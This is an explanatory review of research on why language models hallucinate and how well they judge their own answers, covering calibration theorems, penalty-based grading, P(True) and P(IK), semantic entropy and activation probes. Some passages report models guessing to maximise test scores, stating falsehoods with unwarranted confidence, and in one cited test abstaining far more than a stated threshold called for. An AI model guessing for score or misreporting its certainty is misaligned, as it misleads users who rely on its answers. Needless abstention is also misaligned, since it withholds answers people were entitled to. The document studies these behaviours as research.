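The model can also mislabel a valid text as an error because it gives the text a probability below the cut-off. Suppose such texts make up 40% of the training distribution. They then make up 20% of the test and add 20 percentage points to the judging error. A calibrated model must also give 40% of its probability to texts below the cut-off. If few valid texts are among them, those texts receive only a little of that 40%, since each has a tiny probability, and the rest goes to errors.

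For the botanist, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it labels all 365 dates as errors. It is wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, so its judging error is 50%. If only the true date counts as valid, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate when it writes a date is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to texts above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and a model that has finished learning should have no improvement that easy left to make. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it involves only one cut-off. A model could have a small δ and still have a large ECE.

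The correction for the ratio of valid texts to errors is tiny for birthdays, but a yes-or-no question has one valid answer and one error, so the ratio is 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice and illustrate it with a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The model's prediction depends only on the words "out of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" and is wrong at least half the time. It makes these errors because it can't represent the pattern, not because a fact is missing from its training data.

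### What "I don't know" changes

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, because the theorem counts that reply as valid. The bound holds for every model, including this one, because it subtracts the miscalibration term δ. If text from the training distribution always gives the botanist's birthday, a model that always abstains has put all its probability on a reply that never appears in that text. Then δ is 1, and the bound falls below zero.

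Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. If the answer is "I don't know" in 30% of the training exchanges about people like the botanist, a calibrated base model will also abstain about 30% of the time and invent a date in nearly all the other cases. The 2024 proof didn't cover abstention or prompts, which are among the main additions in the later work.

These arguments don't make hallucination inevitable for a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". In OpenAI's summary of the paper, they add that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer those.

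The theorems also make the simplifying assumptions that each text is either valid or an error, each fact has one wording, and questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail, which is plausible but not part of the proof. Users may ask about obscure people far more or less often than the training text mentions them, so the 20% doesn't apply directly to a chat service.

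The one-off argument also does little to explain made-up references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors and indexes repeat a publication's details in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The 2026 paper suggests that the cause may lie in the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

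Post-training could teach a model to abstain when asked for a birthday it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability q of being right, a guess earns q points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever q is above zero.

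*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that on a multiple-choice question, guessing beats abstaining even if the model knows nothing, since a random pick from four options earns 0.25 on average. On an open question, guessing beats abstaining only if the model has some signal better than noise.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score below an invented answer.

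They also compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model had higher accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower in the first test because it declined to answer more questions, not because it knew less.

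The calculation shows what a test-taker should do to maximise its score. Whether it explains the behaviour of real models depends on how much developers optimise for such scores. Kalai and colleagues state that developers in effect do so when they choose data, methods and models for release, but don't measure how much hallucination this causes. The argument therefore establishes an incentive to guess, but doesn't show that this incentive causes real models to hallucinate.

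### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to make errors cost something and to state the cost in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs L points. A model with probability q of being right expects to earn

q − (1 − q) × L

from answering. This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the second figure as 2.)

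Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Under ordinary grading, a guess earns 0.3 points on average. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess earns an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, and the model should abstain.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
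| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

An equivalent rule gives t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, abstaining scores 0.75 and answering scores an expected 0.3, so abstaining is still the better choice.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt and applying it to mainstream benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. No single level of caution suits every penalty, but a model that is given the penalty can do well under any of them by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when they carry a large one.

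Some evaluations already penalise errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in 2026, includes a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. This corresponds to t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues suggest also stating the rule in the prompt. *UtilityBench* (2026) addresses the related problem that some errors are worse than others.

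### Why guesses sound certain

Neither argument explains why a guess sounds confident, since the theorems don't distinguish between hedged and unhedged falsehoods. A base model probably picks up its confident tone from the text it imitates. For example, the author of an obituary knew the date of birth and had no reason to write "probably", and a model can copy the sentence's form without knowing the date. Kalai and Vempala remark in a footnote that a model is unlikely to break off and admit that it has no idea if its training text contains no such retractions.

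Right-or-wrong grading favours answering over abstaining, but it doesn't always favour certainty over hedging. If a grader only checks whether the correct date appears, "I think it was 14 October" gets the same point as "14 October". The penalty rule likewise deducts as much for a hedged error as for an unhedged one. At t = 0.75, a model could follow the rule perfectly while stating answers without hedging when it has a 76% chance of being right. A reader who took those statements as 95% certain would overestimate their accuracy by 19 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out phrases such as "I would guess".

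### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the stated rule on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, every model scored below zero, which is what it would have scored by never answering. A negative score at 0.75 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct. The test can therefore detect overconfidence in the decision to answer without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage or reading token probabilities.

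They also tested whether the new scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule stated, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which fell from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1 point for errors, it raised every model's score, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped slightly when the rule set no penalty for errors, but in that condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain.

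Models responded less to the stakes in other tests. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the stated penalties grew, so their scores collapsed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference. Scores on a set of expert-level questions improved when the researchers made that decision for the models, applying the best policy to each model's stated confidence. Models can also be too cautious. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though the instructions set the threshold at 10%.

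Moon's experiments show how easily a rise in abstention can be mistaken for following the rule. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at several stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. After he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase it. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

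These models might have failed because they couldn't judge their chances, so Moon showed each model its earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. This result may not apply to larger systems, because the models come from four related training recipes and the frontier models in the SimpleQA test did respond to the threshold. The incentive argument concerns what scoring would teach models over time, so the result doesn't undermine it. But it shows that a developer can't get the intended behaviour from a small model just by writing the rule into the prompt.

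Moon also moved the decision outside the model. He rescaled each answer's P(True) using questions with known answers, and accepted the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. When he rescaled and tested on the same questions, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. When he tested on different questions, it did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75. An outside program can enforce the threshold, but it still needs an estimate of the model's accuracy that is reliable on new questions.

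## Can models judge their own answers? The self-evaluation experiments

A confidence threshold needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested whether a model can supply this estimate itself, and later studies still build on their experiments. They mostly used base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They began with multiple choice questions, hoping that a model with calibrated probabilities over a list of options could also evaluate its own answers.

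### Calibration on lettered options

Each prompt gave a question, listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on, and asked for the answer. The researchers read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the letters. This avoids the problem of phrasing, since each letter is a single token.

In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects. The same was true on LogiQA, which was hard for them, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. It was worse when the model had to copy out the full text of its chosen option. Across the BIG Bench tasks, calibration had no noticeable correlation with accuracy, so a model could be bad at a task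 and still give sensible probabilities.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and the models' probabilities for the new option were badly calibrated. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and putting 20 examples in the prompt didn't help.

In ordinary multiple choice, a model only has to compare the options with one another. If the question asks for the first US president and the options are Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson, Washington is easily the best choice. To use "none of the above" properly, the model has to decide whether Washington is right, not just better than the other options. Open questions also require this judgment because they have no list of options. Good calibration on lettered choices could therefore overstate how well a model judges its own answers.

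A simpler format gave better results. The researchers took the correct option and a random wrong option from each question, showed them to the model one at a time, and asked whether each was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### P(True): judging an answer already given

Kadavath and colleagues applied the true-or-false format to the model's own answers. The model first answers a question in its own words. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and that answer, labelled as a "proposed answer", and must say whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). They tested this on trivia questions (TriviaQA), missing words in story passages (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8K) and Python programming tasks.

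A model has more trouble judging its own answers than options from a test, because the wrong answers it produces are usually ones it rates as plausible, while random wrong options are often silly. The model also gets no explicit indication of whether it or someone else wrote the proposed answer. Models of any size could sort answers from small models into right and wrong more easily than answers from large ones.

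Without examples from the same test, P(True) was poorly calibrated. Scores were typically close to 50%, although correct answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones. The paper calls this condition "zero-shot", which normally means that the prompt contains no examples, but its prompt included six general-purpose worked examples written by the researchers. When they instead used 20 examples from the same test, the scores became reasonably well calibrated. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, improved much less.

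Showing the model more of its own answers also helped. The researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked the model whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third US president, and the ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington. The model has to judge Monroe, and Jefferson's appearing twice gives it some evidence against that answer. Seeing the extra answers helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on code and written maths solutions.

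P(True) could also be used to filter answers. The answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 50% were correct much more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Some of the trends with size are hard to interpret, however, because the small models got almost every programming and maths problem wrong and could therefore earn an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

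The researchers also tested whether varied answers are a sign of ignorance by sampling 200 answers per question and measuring their spread. On trivia, the spread was lower when the model knew the answer. On programming tasks, this signal became less useful as models got larger, because larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked. Grouping answers by meaning solves this only if different programs that do the same job are put in the same group.

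### P(IK): predicting success before answering

Unlike P(True), P(IK) is predicted from the question alone, without an answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues had to train models to make this prediction. For each question, the model generated 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The model learned to predict the share of its answers that would be correct, in this case 67%. The prediction came from a "value head", a small extra output that turns the activations at the last token of the question into a single score. The researchers also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

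A high success rate doesn't always show knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number (one that isn't prime) between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model after its value head was trained either on trivia questions only or on every task in the table except GSM8K. GSM8K was therefore new to the value head in both cases. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's answers to it were correct.

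| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing words (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

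On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and separated known from unknown questions well. Its performance on other tasks varied. After training on trivia alone, it separated known from unknown questions even better in arithmetic than in trivia, but its probabilities for arithmetic were miscalibrated. Adding arithmetic to the training lowered the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to almost everything, including passages that the model could complete. The resulting Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that would result from predicting 50% every time.

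P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. The model estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly answer "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and a 78% chance when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. This happened even though the researchers had trained P(IK) only on questions without articles. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

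Hints for maths problems had a similar effect. The more of a correct solution the model saw, the higher its P(IK) tended to be. Hints taken from other problems lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower scores than good hints, but still partly misled the model.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

P(IK) could score well without any self-knowledge, because some trivia questions are hard for nearly every model and a classifier could predict failures just by recognising those questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web pages.

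The experiment used only trivia questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. There were 650 that only model A got right and 826 that only model B got right.

| Average P(IK) | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident about the questions that only it could answer than about those that only the other could answer, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. P(IK) therefore measures more than general difficulty, which would have made both models more confident about the same group of questions. The effect was small, and even on the questions that only it got right, each model's average P(IK) was below 50%.

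A second experiment gave mixed results. The researchers trained each model to predict the successes of both. B predicted its own successes better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two predicted A's successes equally well, at 0.863.

The question has stayed open because later studies seemed to find no self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly, without seeing its answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well, and we can't tell from these figures whether either model had learned to distinguish Llama's successes from its failures. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better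 at judging both models' work. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter, which helps in judging any model's answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain why testing a model on a full set of questions can hide its self-knowledge. They studied three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Because the models agreed so often, classifiers trained on another model's activations for the same question predicted a model's successes about as well as classifiers trained on its own.

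When Ashuach and colleagues, like Kadavath and colleagues before them, tested only questions on which the two models' results differed, the model's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions. On TriviaQA, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, including for a 32-billion-parameter model they tested separately. They found no such advantage on maths problems, perhaps because a problem's difficulty comes from its structure, which is available to every model, whereas a fact may be in one model's weights and missing from another's.

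The size of the advantage is hard to interpret. On these questions, the other model fails whenever the target model succeeds, so any signs of its own success indicate that the target failed, which makes its classifier look worse. Both classifiers also partly detect fairly crude signals. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, much of the ability to predict success remained, which suggests that the predictions depend heavily on familiarity with the subject.

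Models don't seem to have much privileged insight into their own behaviour either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that averaging other models' predictions about their own behaviour gave a better forecast of a model's behaviour than that model's own predictions did.

### What the 2022 results support

The paper's findings were largely favourable, as its title suggests, although people often summarise it as showing that models don't know their limits. With a suitable format, and with examples or training, the larger models produced probabilities that tracked their success on many tasks. P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of task, but most of the error there was underconfidence. A system that relied on such scores would withhold answers it could have given correctly.

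GSM8K was an exception. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was mostly underconfident about these maths problems. Training on four tasks improved its calibration overall but left it overconfident. More varied training can therefore improve the scores on an unfamiliar task while replacing underconfidence with overconfidence, which is riskier.

The favourable results came under conditions that most users of a chat assistant don't have. P(True) needed about 20 examples from the same test to be well calibrated, and someone with a new question doesn't have those. P(IK) came from a classifier trained on the model's record on thousands of questions, so it doesn't show that a model will give the same information when asked. Most of the tasks had short answers, and a program could check the answers to all of them. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that their tests don't distinguish truth from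 what people say. If a mistaken belief is common enough in the training text, a model may give it a high P(True) for the same reason it gave that answer.

### A temperature adjustment for an RLHF model

Post-training is the largest difference between these experiments and present-day assistants. Kadavath and colleagues ran one quick test on models they had fine-tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models at first looked very badly calibrated. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the replies that earn the most reward, which makes its probabilities too extreme.

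They corrected most of this by changing the temperature, a setting that makes a probability distribution flatter or more peaked. Raising the temperature to T replaces each probability p with

p^(1/T)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 2.5, a model that gave two options 95% and 5% now gives them about 76% and 24%, and a split of 99% to 1% becomes about 86% to 14%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's most likely answer doesn't change. The same temperature largely restored calibration on three different tests, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the probabilities in a fairly uniform way and had not destroyed the information in them.

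The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't fix. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds the same initial problem in newer models. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and the tuned versions are more accurate on MMLU but worse calibrated. These results and the temperature fix concern token probabilities, not the percentages that chat models state.

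### Self-checks against simpler signals

Asking a model to check its answer takes an extra run, so the check is worthwhile only if it beats the signals the first run already provides. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, made this comparison for five small open models on TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning questions. Each model scored the text of every option, and the highest-scoring option became its answer.

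Phalod calculated two such scores for each option, the average and the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. He converted each set of scores into probabilities over the options and used the highest probability as the model's confidence. For the self-check, he took the answer with the best average score and asked the same model whether it was correct, which is a version of P(True). The table shows the AUROC of each signal.

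| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
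| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC, the self-check ranked answers best for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. It didn't help with TinyLlama or the DeepSeek model, but they answered only 28% of the questions correctly, which is close to guessing among four options. On TruthfulQA, the self-check ranked answers worse than the sum did for every model. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 means its wrong answers usually received higher confidence than its right ones.

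Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false. This would fit the example of the botanist's misprinted birthday, which the model would not correct by rechecking its answer. He presents the suggestion as an interpretation because the two tests differ in many other ways.

The difference affects how often a system must abstain. Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of the answers a system gives to be wrong. On ARC, Qwen2.5 7B could answer 46% of the questions within that limit using the self-check, 33% using the sum and less than 1% using the average. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 12% using the sum, but less than 1% using either of the other signals.

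The self-check and the sum are not entirely comparable, because the sum and the average can pick different options. Phi-2's self-check ranked its ARC answers better than the sum did. Yet when the model answered only the 80% of questions on which it was most confident, 39% of its answers were wrong with the self-check and 33% with the sum, probably because the sum picked the correct answer more often.

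A self-check that ranked answers well could also be poorly calibrated. On ARC, the self-check of Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.239, compared with 0.166 for the average, even though it ranked the answers far better. The wording of the check sometimes mattered too. A different opening sentence raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 1.5B on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod's check appears to have used neither the 20 examples nor the extra sampled answers that helped in 2022, so his results show the limits of a simple self-check and don't overturn the earlier findings.

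Simpler signals also predict correctness well on open questions. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the probability of the model's answer had an AUROC of 0.861 to 0.891. Adding the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", raised the range to 0.876 to 0.902. A self-check therefore has little room to do better on trivia. It has more room on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, where the answer's probability alone scored 0.695 to 0.747.

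*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty on trivia, maths and code. The two best overall measured how far a model's sampled answers agreed with one another. Kadavath and colleagues had used the same kind of information when they showed a model its other answers, but these two methods calculate the agreement directly instead of relying on the model to detect it.

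P(True) still ranks answers better than it estimates their chances of being right. On MMLU, Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.807 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.707 for Gemma 3 27B, with an ECE of about 0.2 for both. They then trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model on records of which answers each of these models had got right. This reduced the ECE to 0.017 for Llama and 0.037 for Gemma. Training one predictor on the records of eight models raised the AUROC further, to 0.890 for Llama and 0.865 for Gemma.

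That predictor worked well on models it hadn't seen in training but less well on new datasets, a weakness P(IK) also had in 2022. Xiao and colleagues had to rescale its scores using 5% of the new dataset, or roughly 700 answers already marked as right or wrong, to match the calibration of a predictor trained on that dataset.

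## What happens inside a model when it is confidently wrong

When a model confidently states a falsehood, its probabilities may still be spread across many different answers, which is a sign of uncertainty that the reply leaves out. The probabilities may instead favour the same wrong answer every time, in which case there may be no sign of uncertainty to find. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by comparing repeated answers, training classifiers on activations, and changing activations to see how the stated confidence responds.

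### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, the errors that change from one sample to the next. The model answers the same question ten times. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in most of their tests, compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

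semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

This simple version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses their token probabilities, and the two perform about equally well. The table applies the simple version to four invented sets of ten answers.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris every time, in three wordings | 0 |
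| Target of the drug sotorasib | KRAS G12C six times, KRAS G12D four times | 0.67 |
| Birthday missing from the training data | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| Birthday misprinted in the training data | The same wrong date every time | 0 |

The entropy for the drug is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or 0.67. Without the grouping, the three wordings of "Paris" would count as separate answers. If they appeared five, three and two times, the entropy would be 1.03, higher than for the drug.

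The invented birthday gets the highest score possible with ten answers, so a system could easily flag it. But the misprinted birthday gets the same score as Paris, so no cut-off can reject the misprinted birthday and keep Paris. Drawing more samples wouldn't help.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, using six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). A classifier trained on the models' activations scored 0.687 and did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions.

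Some of the remaining errors came from how the method grouped answers. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply. To apply the method to longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers agreed with the claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

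An activation classifier could also detect repeated errors, so Farquhar and colleagues took its lower score as a sign that arbitrary errors were a principal category of mistakes. This is plausible for the models they tested, although the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset and might have improved with more. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, while errors repeated in every sample stay as frequent or become more so. If so, methods that look for disagreement between samples would miss a larger share of the errors in larger models.

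### Certain errors about facts the model knows

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They looked for CHOKE errors in Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions.

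An error had to pass three checks. First, to show that it knew the fact, the model had to answer the question correctly six times out of six after a prompt with three solved examples, once using the most likely token at every step and five times using random sampling. Second, it had to get the same question wrong after a different prompt. Third, its certainty in the wrong answer had to exceed a threshold. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy.

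The study used two prompts to induce the errors. In the "child" setting, a pupil with a big school project asks for help with the tricky parts. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, two students face a test so hard that most people get at most three of the four questions right. Alice asks the questions, and Bob, the weaker student, only needs to pass. This prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

Between 10% and 40% of the resulting hallucinations exceeded the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. These percentages are shares of the errors that the two prompts induced on questions the model could answer. Most models made more than 1,000 of these errors on samples of up to 20,000 known questions. Simhi and colleagues chose the prompts to induce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often high-certainty errors occur in ordinary use.

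A model can exceed the threshold without being nearly certain. The researchers set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, which for the base version of Mistral in the child setting was a probability of 0.5. About 20% of that model's errors exceeded it, but even a calibrated model is wrong on 40% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence. The instruction-tuned version provides stronger evidence of confident error, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

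Any imperfect measure of certainty will leave some errors above the threshold, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions caused high-certainty errors in both settings. They divided the number of questions that did so in both settings by the number that did so in at least one. This overlap ranged from 7% to 36%, compared with 2% to 13% for randomly chosen hallucinations. It exceeded chance by a statistically significant margin in every comparison, so the errors aren't just noise. But only some of the questions recur. If both settings have the same number of these questions, an overlap of 36% means that about half the questions from each setting also appear in the other, and 7% means about one in eight.

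All these errors lie inside the knowledge boundary, because the model reliably answers the question correctly after a plain prompt. The 2024 survey of knowledge boundaries calls such facts prompt-sensitive knowledge. Repeating the question after the same misleading text may produce the same wrong answer, while asking it plainly would probably reveal the contradiction. Simhi and colleagues exclude from their percentages any false beliefs that a model holds with certainty, such as a misprint that it repeats after any prompt.

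Another possible explanation for the Alice-Bob results is that the model is predicting what Bob would write. A base model continues text, and this text describes a weak student taking a hard test, so a wrong answer may be a reasonable prediction. High certainty in that answer would then not be overconfidence about the fact itself. This explanation fits the child setting less well, since nothing in that setting suggests that the answers will be wrong.

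### Wrong answers that resemble correct recall

Semantic entropy and token probabilities show only which answers the model is likely to give. Its activations might still differ between a true answer and a false one that it is equally likely to give. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) by having Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth.

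Earlier research had traced how models recall such facts. The early layers gather information about the person at the tokens of the name, the middle layers pass it to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers pick out the detail that completes the sentence. Cheang and colleagues blocked the middle step and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed an error as associated, meaning it depended on what the model had learned about the person. They classed the other errors as unassociated.

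A model might complete the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but it draws on a strong link between Obama and Chicago in the training text. By contrast, a model that has learned almost nothing about someone named Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland, and her name would have little influence on the choice.

The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B, measured by AUROC.

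| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well. The answer's probability detected associated errors no better than chance, and even the best activation classifier was far less reliable on them than on unassociated errors. Mistral showed the same pattern. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

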